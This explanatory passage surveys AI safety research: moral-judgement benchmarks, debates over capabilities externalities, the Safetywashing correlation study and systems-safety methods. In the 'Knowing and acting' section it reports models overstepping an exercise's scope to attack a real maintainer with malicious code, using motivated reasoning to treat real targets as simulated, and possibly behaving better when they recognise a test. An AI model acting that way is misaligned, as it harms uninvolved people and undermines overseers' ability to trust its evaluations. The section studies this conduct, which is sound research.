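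ETHICS is less exposed to some of this criticism. It names the moral theory behind each part and is meant to measure moral knowledge, not to supply it. It also excludes contested cases, which makes averaging less of a problem. But the criticism applies fully when someone uses an ETHICS classifier to decide what an agent may do, as in the Jiminy Cricket experiments.

In their revised paper, the Delphi team still called the model descriptive but placed it within a larger theory. The philosopher John Rawls had proposed studying the moral judgements of many people from the bottom up, and later added principles of justice from the top down. He called this method reflective equilibrium. People using it sometimes revise a principle to fit common sense and sometimes reject a common belief because it is unjust. Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi as a first step in the bottom-up half. They thereby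 conceded much of the objection to averages, since under this method a majority can be wrong and something else must correct it. Their position does not settle who would be responsible for a harmful verdict.

Jiang and colleagues also argued that AI systems could no longer avoid moral judgement. Such systems were already screening job applications and driving cars, and Jiang and colleagues thought they worked too fast and on too large a scale for regulation and human supervision to be enough. The revision added the philosopher Regina Rini as an author and an appendix on who the annotators were. Both changes addressed complaints by Talat and colleagues, who had wanted experts from other disciplines and evidence for the claim that the annotators were diverse. A journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

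### Would capable models learn ethics anyway?

Another objection to ETHICS is that it measures something that will improve without any special effort. A model that understands people well enough to be useful, or dangerous, should also be able to predict what they consider wrong. The ETHICS results gave some support to this objection. RoBERTa-large, which has the same design as BERT-large but about ten times as much pretraining data, averaged 68.0% on the ordinary test, against BERT-large's 56.1%. Larger versions of GPT-3 also did better across the four sizes tested, though scores rose slowly with size.

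If models gain moral knowledge as their general ability improves, a rising ETHICS score is little evidence that anyone has made AI safer. Hendrycks has argued, however, that teaching models shared values adds less to their general capability than teaching them users' preferences. The benchmark could still have been useful in 2020, because some writers believed the machine learning of the day could not handle machine ethics, and ETHICS gave them a way to check.

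Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023) that part of the problem of specifying human values had turned out easier than MIRI had suggested. MIRI's researchers had stressed how hard it is to specify what people value, because any simple instruction leaves out things people care about. By 2023 GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people could, and Barnett argued that developers could use its answers as the specification. He did not claim that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand human values.

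Yudkowsky and MIRI's Rob Bensinger replied that they had expected a sufficiently capable system to know what people want, and that the main difficulty had always been making the system pursue it.

The two sides were partly discussing different problems. A model that answers moral questions well gives developers a better training target than a count of clicks or game points. But Atari experiments by Leike and colleagues had shown in 2018 that an agent trained to maximise a learned target can exploit the target's errors. The utility function that rated $100,000 above $101,101 would have been a poor target, even though RoBERTa-large ordered 79.5% of the ordinary test pairs correctly. Answers to test questions also don't show how the model will act when it has a task to finish.

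### Knowing and acting

AISI got direct evidence on whether a model can be tested on moral judgement in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and its maintainer. The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but AISI had left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI's security team discovered the problem after detecting unusual data transfers, according to the institute's *Incident Report*.

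During the attack on the software project, the model referred to its targets in its reasoning as "personas", as if they were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistaken belief explained the attack. In long tasks, a model periodically replaces its full history with a summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue, using simulated tools that could not reach the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

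With about four additions of information about the harm, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they also included a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

All of the seven models in this experiment except Claude Opus 5.5 often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

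Only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. These results therefore don't quite show a model that knows an act is wrong and does it anyway. Benchmarks like ETHICS present the moral question, but in ordinary work the model has to notice it unprompted.

When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, it often reasoned badly. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have allowed the model to carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues called this a form of motivated reasoning and thought it probably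 came from training that favours finishing tasks. This explanation is tentative because they had no access to details of that training.

They also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises to see how common such attacks were. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
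|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Good behaviour in a test can mislead as much as good answers. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5's stated reasons were mainly about the difficulty of an attack, so it might attack if that were easier. These reasons are also uncertain evidence, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its behaviour.

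The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret for another reason. In 89% of its runs, its output described the tool results as fabricated, so the model may have acted differently than it would on the real internet. The attacks were still outside its instructions.

The newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to raise the possibility that they were being tested for alignment. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

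## Can safety progress be separated from general capability?

On ETHICS and some other safety benchmarks, a higher score may just mean that the model is more capable. To deal with this problem, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Thomas Woodside (Hendrycks's co-author on the *Pragmatic AI Safety* posts) proposed in 2022 that researchers should report a method's effects on both a safety metric and general capability, and should prefer methods that improve only the safety metric.

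General capability here means skill at typical tasks, including reasoning, planning and following clear instructions. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested estimating it with common measures such as accuracy on ImageNet or reward in Atari games. They excluded specialised uses such as climate modelling.

### From mixed effects to a rule

The argument starts from the claim that intelligence can help or harm safety. A more intelligent model can avoid more accidents, but it can also do more damage if it has bad goals or someone misuses it. A knowledgeable, quick-witted person is not necessarily honest or kind, and Hendrycks and Mazeika applied the same distinction to machines. One forum reader asked whether what is true of people must be true of every agent, but the argument requires only that a machine could be intelligent without being good.

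A researcher can raise a model's score on a safety metric by improving that property alone or by making the model better at everything, so that the safety score rises too. The published safety gain may look the same either way, but the second approach also makes the model more capable, so its overall effect on risk is unclear. Hendrycks and Mazeika called this side effect on capabilities a capabilities externality.

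Ordinary progress raises safety scores even when no one is aiming for it. Pretraining, for example, improved robustness and anomaly detection as well as accuracy. An agent that plans further ahead can reach harder goals, and may also be more careful about actions it can't undo. Safety research therefore contributes only if it makes models safer than they would have become anyway. For this reason, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended improving the balance between safety and capability and, more cautiously, avoiding any side effects that advance general capabilities.

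The argument supports the first recommendation better than the second, because if capability has mixed effects, a small increase is not clearly harmful. Hendrycks and Mazeika also argued that safety researchers need not add to capability because so many people already work on it. Hendrycks later added that, with so much money and competition behind more powerful models, researchers can easily persuade themselves that a particular gain in capability is worth the risk.

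### Above the trend line

Anomaly detection was their main example. They plotted image classifiers by their accuracy on ImageNet and their AUROC for detecting anomalies. More accurate classifiers generally detected anomalies better, so a researcher could raise AUROC just by training a better classifier. But the trend line reached only about 88% AUROC at perfect accuracy. To do better, researchers need methods that lift a model above the line:

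gain beyond the trend = AUROC − (a + b × accuracy)

Here a and b are the line's intercept and slope. Suppose the line rises 0.4 points for every point of accuracy, so that it predicts an AUROC of 78% at 75% accuracy and 80% at 80% accuracy. If a larger network raises accuracy from 75% to 80% and AUROC from 78% to 80%, AUROC has improved only as much as the line predicts. If a new detector instead raises AUROC to 85% while accuracy stays at 75%, the result is seven points above the line.

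The 88% figure is an extrapolation, because no classifier has perfect accuracy, and a different set of anomalies would give a different line. The example still shows that safety and general capability can progress separately. Anomaly detection researchers often keep the classifier fixed and change only how they use its outputs, so its accuracy stays the same. Hendrycks and Woodside also approved of research on adversarial robustness, because almost none of its papers had improved ordinary accuracy. They did not want researchers to make models less capable, because developers would then be less likely to use the results.

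### Truthfulness and human preferences

Some popular safety goals, such as truthfulness, did worse under the rule. A model can become more truthful by becoming more accurate, better calibrated or more honest. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside counted accuracy as a capability and the other two as safety goals. A model built to discover as many truths as possible would be a general research machine, and people would probably use it to build more powerful AI. A model can become more honest without learning anything new, by no longer asserting what it represents as false.

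Hendrycks and Mazeika had similar doubts about learning from human preferences, which Leike and colleagues had proposed in 2018. By 2022, developers were using it to train language models on many tasks, including summarising, answering questions and writing code. Hendrycks and Mazeika pointed out that users prefer smarter models, so training a model on user preferences can amount to making it more intelligent. Companies had long collected the same sort of data to improve translation, search and advertising, but had not described it as data about human values.

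Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted researchers to model values such as wellbeing, autonomy, friendship and promise-keeping instead. These matter more to people than a well-written summary, and they contain less information about how to do general tasks. The separation is imperfect, as the authors recognised, because a system that judges actions by their consequences needs to predict those consequences, and better prediction is a general capability.

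The case against preference learning was strongest where raters mainly rewarded competence. If raters compare a polite refusal with a recipe for a poison, their preferences also reflect safety. A single training method can therefore affect both capability and safety, so taking the two measurements the rule requires is more useful here than judging the method as a whole.

### An argument under an interview

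The most detailed public argument about the rule took place on LessWrong in early 2023, after users read the *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said capability and alignment research were "almost the same thing" and that progress on each had helped the other. He also expected deep learning to solve the problems of both.

Paul Christiano, who had done early work on learning from human feedback, disagreed with part of this. He worried most about AI systems that try to cause harm, and thought what mattered was how safe a system is by the time it becomes capable enough to be dangerous. In his view, weak systems were never going to kill everyone, so making them stronger sooner does not help, even if the stronger ones understand better that people don't want to die. He accepted that smarter systems would crash fewer cars and make fewer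 strategic blunders, but considered such accidents a small part of the danger.

Christiano rejected the advice to avoid capabilities externalities. He argued that much of the work that makes AI safer also makes it more useful, and that abandoning it would sacrifice realistic approaches to safety for small delays. Hendrycks replied that researchers had plenty of topics without such externalities, including adversarial robustness, trojans, anomaly detection, transparency and honesty.

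Christiano doubted the list, arguing that unreliability and confident falsehoods were keeping companies from using AI in many products, so any real improvement in robustness or honesty would make those products more valuable. Hendrycks answered that commercial value differs from general capability. Work on robustness to attack, for example, tends to lower ImageNet accuracy, and Hendrycks could not name a leading model whose accuracy came from interpretability research.

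The distinction makes the rule measurable, but it leaves out one way safety work can speed up AI. If safer systems reach the market sooner, they bring in money for the next generation, as Critch had feared in 2020. Hendrycks and Woodside considered this effect very small compared with that of direct work on capability. They also thought the same objection would count against even talking about existential risk, since that draws attention and investment to AI too.

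The two sides differed over the exchange rate as well. In Christiano's view, a project that produces ten units of safety and one of capability is better than a project that produces one unit of safety and none of capability. Christiano suggested judging research by

net value = safety progress − X × acceleration of AI

where X is the harm done by one unit of acceleration. The larger project is then worth 10 − X and the smaller one 1, so the larger is better whenever X is below nine. A strict rule against externalities would choose the smaller project whatever the value of X.

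Hendrycks and Mazeika were closer to agreeing with Christiano on whether researchers should build more capable models to study them. Hendrycks and Mazeika had already considered the objection that studying some long-term safety problems requires such models. They replied that other people would build the models anyway, and that safety researchers had enough to do in the meantime. They were even more sceptical of companies that trusted their own motives and therefore wanted to win the race. Christiano also leaned towards waiting for stronger models, because easy discoveries could still be made later, but he did not think this justified putting off useful work indefinitely.

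Hendrycks's main example of harm was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI's alignment researchers had trained on human preferences to follow instructions. He argued that ChatGPT came out considerably earlier because of it, which pushed Google to compete and drew billions of dollars into AI. Christiano instead blamed ChatGPT's free public release, and noted that Anthropic had trained a similar assistant earlier and used it for research without attracting much notice.

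Altman's account partly supports both of them. OpenAI had offered the underlying model to developers for about ten months before it built ChatGPT, so the training had not caused the rush by itself. But without the training, OpenAI would have had much less to release.

### Putting a price on the side effects

A month later, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, took a harder line. It argued that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from unaligned general AI should regard faster public progress towards such AI as obviously bad, and that exceptions would need much stronger evidence than people usually offered.

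Christiano answered in the comments with a rough estimate of what safety research costs through its side effects:

cost as a share of the benefit = A × B × C

Christiano used three rough figures to compare the harm existential safety researchers do by speeding up capability with the benefit of their safety work. They make up 1% to 10% of all AI researchers, by Christiano's estimate. Christiano guessed that when they ignore side effects, they speed up capability 10% as much as they would by working on it directly, and assumed that a month of capability progress does 10 times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good. Multiplying these figures puts the harm between 0.01 × 0.1 × 10 = 1% and 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 10% of the benefit. Christiano's own estimate was nearer 1%, because better chips and experience with products also speed up AI, so research is responsible for only part of the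 pace.

As Christiano said, everything depends on B, which is how much safety researchers advance capability relative to capability researchers. Many people in the safety community seemed to think B was about 1, or 10 when the safety work was good. If B is 1, the harm rises to between 10% and 100% of the benefit, and if B is 10, it equals or exceeds the benefit.

Nobody had measured B, and an average might not be the right thing to measure. If most projects have almost no effect on capability and a few have a very large one, those few still matter even though the average project is harmless. Hendrycks's argument about InstructGPT concerned such a project. The two measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika asked for could help find these projects even if Christiano's estimate is right for typical research.

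### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Neither side in these exchanges had much data on how safety benchmarks relate to capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues collected some for *Safetywashing* (NeurIPS 2024). The title is their term for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. Hendrycks supplied the idea for the study and had helped create several of the benchmarks it examined.

The researchers took 26 open chat models and 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and everyday reasoning. They put all the scores on a common scale and combined them into one capability score for each model:

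capability score of model i = Σ_j w_j × B_ij

Each model's capability score is a weighted sum of its test scores, with weights chosen to make the models differ as much as possible from one another (the first principal component). This single number captured 70.8% of the variation in the test scores. The models' capability ranking was then compared with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The rank correlation is 100% if the two orders match, −100% if one reverses the other, and around zero if they are unrelated.

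A benchmark can look like a test of safety and still track capability. In an invented example, five models take a quiz on household dangers, such as which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. Testers also record how often each model refuses to help a user who wants to poison a neighbour.

| Model | Capability score | Quiz answers correct | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
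| A | −4 | 40% | 60% |
| B | −1 | 55% | 90% |
| C | 0 | 52% | 70% |
| D | 2 | 70% | 50% |
| E | 4 | 80% | 80% |

For n models without ties, the rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. On the quiz, only B and C are out of order, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. For refusals, they add up to 20, so the correlation is zero. If one company makes both C and D, it could announce that its new model scores 18 points higher on a safety quiz, even though the new model refuses fewer poisoners.

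The table below shows some of Ren and colleagues' results. They scored every benchmark so that higher means safer. For the calibration and image rows, they used accuracy instead of the capability score.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two models | 62.1% |
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 82.2% |
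| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's views back | −66.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Brier score | Calibration mixed with accuracy | 95.5% |
| RMS calibration error | Calibration alone | 20.1% |
| ImageNet-A | Difficult natural photographs | 97.9% |
| Gradient attacks on ImageNet | Small hostile changes to images | −41.8% |
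| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined were highly correlated with capability. They called any correlation below 40% low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

The results back up the doubts about truthfulness. TruthfulQA mostly rewarded accuracy, whereas calibration was nearly independent of accuracy when the researchers measured it properly. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, hides this because it is the sum of two parts:

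average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. The first part is therefore zero for both. But the second part is 0.24 for the less accurate model and 0.0475 for the other, so the less accurate model's Brier score is about five times as bad. RMS calibration error is the square root of the first part alone.

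Preference benchmarks did track capability, as Hendrycks and Mazeika had suspected, but so did ETHICS, which came from the line of research they had recommended. This doesn't refute their argument, which was about whether teaching a model ethics makes it more capable. The correlation shows that capable models tend to know what people consider wrong. On the behaviour benchmarks, MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy, more capable models tended to do worse.

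Robustness benchmarks also differed in whether they tracked general capability. ImageNet-A once exposed failures that ordinary accuracy missed, but it ranked newer classifiers in almost the same order as ImageNet did. Tests using gradient attacks and jailbreaks still measured something separate from capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that verbal arguments could not have predicted which benchmarks would track capability, and they criticized alignment theory for relying on such arguments. Their own results support verbal arguments more than this conclusion suggests, since the 2022 division of truthfulness had anticipated the calibration result.

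Ren and colleagues also doubted that good norms would prevent misuse. The bias benchmark BBQ has one set of questions whose context leaves the answer open and a comparison set whose context supplies it. The comparison set has a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind reported results on it as a measure of safety. Later work also stopped using Hendrycks and Dietterich's measure, which subtracted errors on clean images. Ren and colleagues therefore recommended that designers of new safety benchmarks report each benchmark's correlation with capability and build a control for capability into the metric, as in RMS calibration error.

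### What a correlation leaves open

A high correlation between a safety benchmark and general capability has at least two explanations. The property itself may improve as models become more capable, in which case safety researchers can work on something else. Or the benchmark may fail to capture the property. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, had a correlation of 77.7%, and Ren and colleagues used this to criticise research on scalable oversight. But GPQA was designed for experiments in which people supervise a model that knows more than they do. These experiments test whether the supervisors reach the truth, which the model's own score does not measure.

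A low correlation with general capability does not prove that a benchmark is good, as the study acknowledged, because random scores would also produce one. WMDP's strongly negative correlations are largely a result of its design, since models lose points for knowledge. The sample was also small. Even with 26 independent models, a correlation near zero would have a margin of error of about 40 percentage points, and these models were not independent, since eight were different sizes of Qwen 1.5.

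adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) summarized the study in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. In a comment on the summary, nostalgebraist raised another problem, that a correlation ignores the size of the differences between scores. If every model scores between 70% and 71%, capability may explain their order perfectly, but no company could advertise the gain. adamk agreed that the variation between models matters too.

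Another commenter, shash42, objected that the correlations describe the history of AI more than they describe the benchmarks. More capable models usually come out later, after more safety research, so safety training may explain some of their better scores. To separate the effects of safety training and capability, researchers would have to change one and hold the other fixed. If developers began to remove dangerous knowledge from their best models, WMDP's correlation could turn positive without any change to its questions. A benchmark's designers could also lower its correlation by choosing which models to include.

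In reply to shash42, adamk accepted that the correlations are not causal and might not hold for later models. TruthfulQA scores, for example, had been less closely correlated with capability among weaker models, and adamk and colleagues expected the correlation for sycophancy to strengthen in the same way. They offered the correlations as a starting point for deciding which problems will remain as models grow. They drew on Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", which holds that methods able to use more computing power eventually outperform cleverer ones that can't. They argued that if scale will fix a safety problem, researchers should spend their limited time and computing budget on other problems.

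Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 rule called for methods that improve safety without affecting capability. By 2024, adamk and colleagues instead described the ideal as a way of training models that makes as many safety properties as possible improve with capability. A successful method of that kind would raise the correlations between safety and capability that *Safetywashing* treats as a warning sign.

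## What did systems engineering and sociotechnical research add?

Between 2020 and 2022, two groups of researchers drew on the study of industrial accidents to argue that scoring a model on its own, as safety benchmarks do, is not enough. They argued that accidents come from interactions among people, organisations and machines, so even a much better model can be part of an unsafe system. Hendrycks and several co-authors addressed people worried about existential risk, while others, including Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, wrote about harm from AI already in use. Both groups treated AI as part of a sociotechnical system, meaning a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and incentives around it.

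### Accidents without a broken part

In May 2016, a Tesla running on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla had not designed the automation to recognise a truck crossing the car's path, so in a sense no part had failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had relied too much on the automation and that its design allowed long periods of inattention. Blaming the cameras, the driver or the design as the single root cause would have missed how they combined.

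The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that accidents are "normal" in some technologies because their parts interact in ways that designers cannot foresee, and trouble spreads from one part to the next before anyone can stop it. Todd La Porte and other researchers were more hopeful. They studied "high-reliability organisations", which run dangerous technology with few accidents, and found habits such as treating small failures as warnings and distrusting simple explanations.

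The engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Software, operators, managers and regulators act as controllers that keep a system out of hazardous states, and they need feedback on whether they are succeeding. Her method for finding weaknesses in this structure is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Dobbe (2022) applied her work to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*.

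An example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's software did not identify the pedestrian, and the test driver was looking at a phone. An STPA of the test programme might have gone roughly like this:

1. Name the loss and the hazard. The loss is a death, and the hazard is a car approaching a person while nobody is ready to brake.
2. Draw the control structure. The software controls the brakes, the driver supervises the software, and managers supervise the driver.
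3. List the unsafe control actions. A controller may fail to act, do the wrong thing, act at the wrong time, or act for too long or too short a time. Here the software may not brake, the driver may not take over, and the managers may not check on the driver.
4. Ask how each could happen. Drivers may stop watching because the software usually works, for example, and managers may have no incentive to check.

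A better detector might also have saved the pedestrian, but examining the whole system reveals other ways the death could have been prevented, which a study of the detector alone would miss.

Systems engineering also explains why a part with a good record in one system can be dangerous in another. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing defended a new subsystem in the 737 MAX by pointing to its success in a military tanker. The MAX version had important differences, and Boeing did not tell pilots about them.

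### The risk equation and the nines

Hendrycks and Mazeika used these ideas in their 2022 guide to existential risk. They described the risk from a particular hazard as

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Hazard means how severe and common the source of danger is, exposure means how much people or property come into contact with it, and vulnerability means how easily it harms them. The multiplication sign only indicates that the factors interact, so the equation is a way to sort remedies, not to calculate a number.

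| Factor | Remedy at a chemical plant | Research area |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Use less dangerous chemicals | Alignment |
| Exposure | Build the plant far from towns | Monitoring |
| Vulnerability | Give workers protective clothing | Robustness |

Systemic safety can reduce all three factors. Monitoring corresponds only loosely to exposure, because an alarm reduces exposure only if somebody acts on it. Hendrycks and Mazeika also gave a version of the formula that divides the risk by people's ability to cope with an accident. They concluded that the risk of losing control of a powerful AI is limitless, because that ability might then be zero. Division by zero is undefined, but their underlying point is sound, because humanity could not recover from extinction.

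They measured reliability in "nines". If a system succeeds with probability p, its number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

Raising the success rate from 99.9% (three nines, or k = 3) to 99.99% (four nines, or k = 4) adds only 0.09 percentage points, but it cuts the chance of failure tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.0001. If the chance of an existential catastrophe were 0.1% a year, the average wait for one would be about 1,000 years, and another nine would extend it to about 10,000. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore argued that each further nine remains very valuable when a single failure would be permanent.

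The probability of failure, p, is hard to estimate. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, and nobody can run such trials for an existential catastrophe.

Leveson, whom Hendrycks and Mazeika cite, also holds that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, gives an example of each. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying is still safe because pilots get fresh measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes. An accurate face-recognition system can do more harm than a poor one if its owner wants to persecute people. Leveson's view is consistent with treating p as the chance that the whole arrangement avoids disaster, but not with using a model's benchmark score as p.

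### Safety culture and the research portfolio

Safety culture means the safety attitudes and habits of the people who build and run a system. Leveson has called it the most important thing to fix to prevent accidents. Hendrycks and Mazeika applied the idea to AI companies and added other influences, such as deadlines, competition, safety teams' budgets and whether safety work is rewarded. They objected to asking every researcher which particular failure a project would prevent, because that question leaves out everything that makes many kinds of failure less likely.

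In a forum post the same year, Hendrycks and Woodside compared such indirect influences to smoking. Smoking may not have caused a particular smoker's cancer, but avoiding cigarettes is still a good way to avoid cancer. The comparison is weak in one respect, as they partly acknowledged, because doctors learned about smoking from large numbers of patients and nobody can collect statistics on existential catastrophes. Hendrycks and Woodside relied instead on factors that had mattered in other dangerous industries. They also warned that research with only an indirect link to existential risk can drift from its purpose.

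They thought the safety culture of machine learning was poor, since many researchers scoffed at any mention of alignment. They expected complaints about danger to make this worse, especially when the complaints came from people who had contributed little to the field. They wanted to offer researchers interesting, well-defined problems and the money to work on them.

Hendrycks and Woodside also wanted safety researchers as a group to work on many problems, though each person could specialise. They compared this to diversifying an investment portfolio. They thought the safety community had put far too much effort into reinforcement learning, while the rest of the field made faster progress with other kinds of deep learning.

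A reader on the Alignment Forum thought the comparison with investors was mistaken. Investors diversify to reduce variance, even if that lowers their expected return, but safety researchers should want the largest expected reduction in existential risk, whatever the variance. The best division of labour then depends on what each person is good at and how much one more person adds to each field. If a line of research helps only once it is complete, it could even be right to put everyone on the most promising one. The reader still leaned towards variety, because trying several approaches shows which ones work.

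Hendrycks and Woodside had another argument that does not depend on variance. They expected the factors behind safety to multiply. A good technical method achieves nothing, for example, if the company that builds advanced AI ignores it. Suppose that success is proportional to

a × b, where a + b = 1

Here a is the share of effort that goes into technical methods and b is the share that goes into safety culture. Their product is 0.25 for an even split, 0.09 for a 90–10 split, and zero if all the effort goes into one, so dividing effort more evenly raises the expected result itself. This holds only when each factor depends on the other. The calculation gives no reason to fund two rival methods for the same job, because they are substitutes.

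### Three problems and their real cases

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three problems from the 2016 agenda with real events. They wrote the paper for a workshop in 2020, and it appeared online four years later.

For safe exploration, Raji and Dobbe chose the Tesla and Uber crashes. Both companies were collecting data on public roads with cars they had to expect would sometimes fail, so the safeguards mattered more than the particular failure. Uber's managers could review how test drivers behaved but rarely did. Raji and Dobbe wrote that the NTSB declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause. Dobbe later wrote, more carefully, that the board identified the driver's role as the probable cause and traced Uber's contributing failures to its culture.

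Their example of a side effect was a privacy lawsuit over the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. The term "side effect" suggests unintended harm, but a company may knowingly accept a harm because it falls on other people. In that case, a better-specified objective will not help.

The case study for scalable oversight was a cancer adviser that used IBM's Watson. A Houston hospital spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy laws kept the developers from using patient records, so they trained the system on guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general, and no doctor trusted the system enough to use it on patients before the programme ended.

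Raji and Dobbe concluded that researchers should study mistakes in engineering practice, check their lists of problems against real cases and consult the people a system affects. Their cases support these recommendations, but a few chosen examples cannot show how common such failures are. Accidents with existing products also cannot reveal problems that only more capable systems would have.

Dobbe's 2022 chapter offers a more general test with four conditions. A controller must have a goal that includes the safety limits, be able to act on the system, be able to observe its state, and have an adequate model of how it behaves. Dobbe applied this test to a Dutch scandal in which the authorities, using a risk-classification system, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare-benefit fraud. The decisions rested on improper data, and the system had no model of how a false accusation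 affects a family and no safeguards against false accusations. Greater accuracy would have reduced their number, but families who were still wrongly accused would have needed a way to challenge the accusations.

### Would companies use hazard analysis?

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, asked people in industry about STPA and an older method, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA). In an FMEA, engineers list the ways each part or step could fail and score every failure from 1 to 10 on three scales:

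risk priority number = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

(The paper describes the third scale in reverse, which would give easily noticed failures higher scores.) Suppose a common nuisance scores 4, 8 and 5, for a number of 160. A very unlikely catastrophe that would be almost impossible to detect might score 10, 1 and 10, for a number of only 100. A team that worked on the highest number first would leave the long-tail risk until later.

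The researchers interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022. All of them worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, but only two were engineers. The interviewer explained each method for about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it for about ten minutes.

The participants had unsystematic practices and no common definition of risk, and they thought both methods would provide useful structure. FMEA was more familiar but largely leaves out the setting in which people use a system. STPA starts from the people affected and what they could lose, but participants expected it to require more training and cooperation between teams. They also doubted that they could draw a control structure for a language model with no fixed use, or score the likelihood of an effect on society. One researcher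 said it was sometimes impossible to know whether a concern was 10% or 90% likely.

Company incentives were another obstacle. Product teams earned credit for launches, and some ethics reviews were optional. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". These findings are consistent with what Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote about safety culture, although the participants were mostly concerned with very different harms.

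These were first impressions from people without training in safety engineering, mostly at large companies in North America. None of them tried either method on a real product for the study, so the study cannot show whether the methods would have prevented harm. Rismani and colleagues also pointed out that neither method can settle whether a system should exist. For example, analyzing software that guesses people's gender could make the software slightly safer without answering the objection that no one should automate the task.

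### Whose harms, and who decides?

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms they described into five types:

- Representational harms reinforce demeaning or narrow ideas about a group. For example, online searches for names common among Black people produced more adverts containing the word "arrest".
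- Allocative harms deny people resources or opportunities, such as housing or a job.
- Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works worse for some groups, as speech recognition has done.
- Interpersonal harms damage relations between people, for instance when technology makes stalking easier.
- Societal harms increase inequality or destabilise social institutions.

These types do not include existential risk, which was Hendrycks and Mazeika's main concern. This is partly because Shelby and colleagues collected harms that researchers had already described, most of them in systems people were using. Their review therefore gives little guidance on dangers that nobody has yet experienced. Hendrycks and Mazeika's list of hazards includes weapons, deception and AI that seeks power, but a welfare office could learn little from it about how to avoid accusing innocent families.

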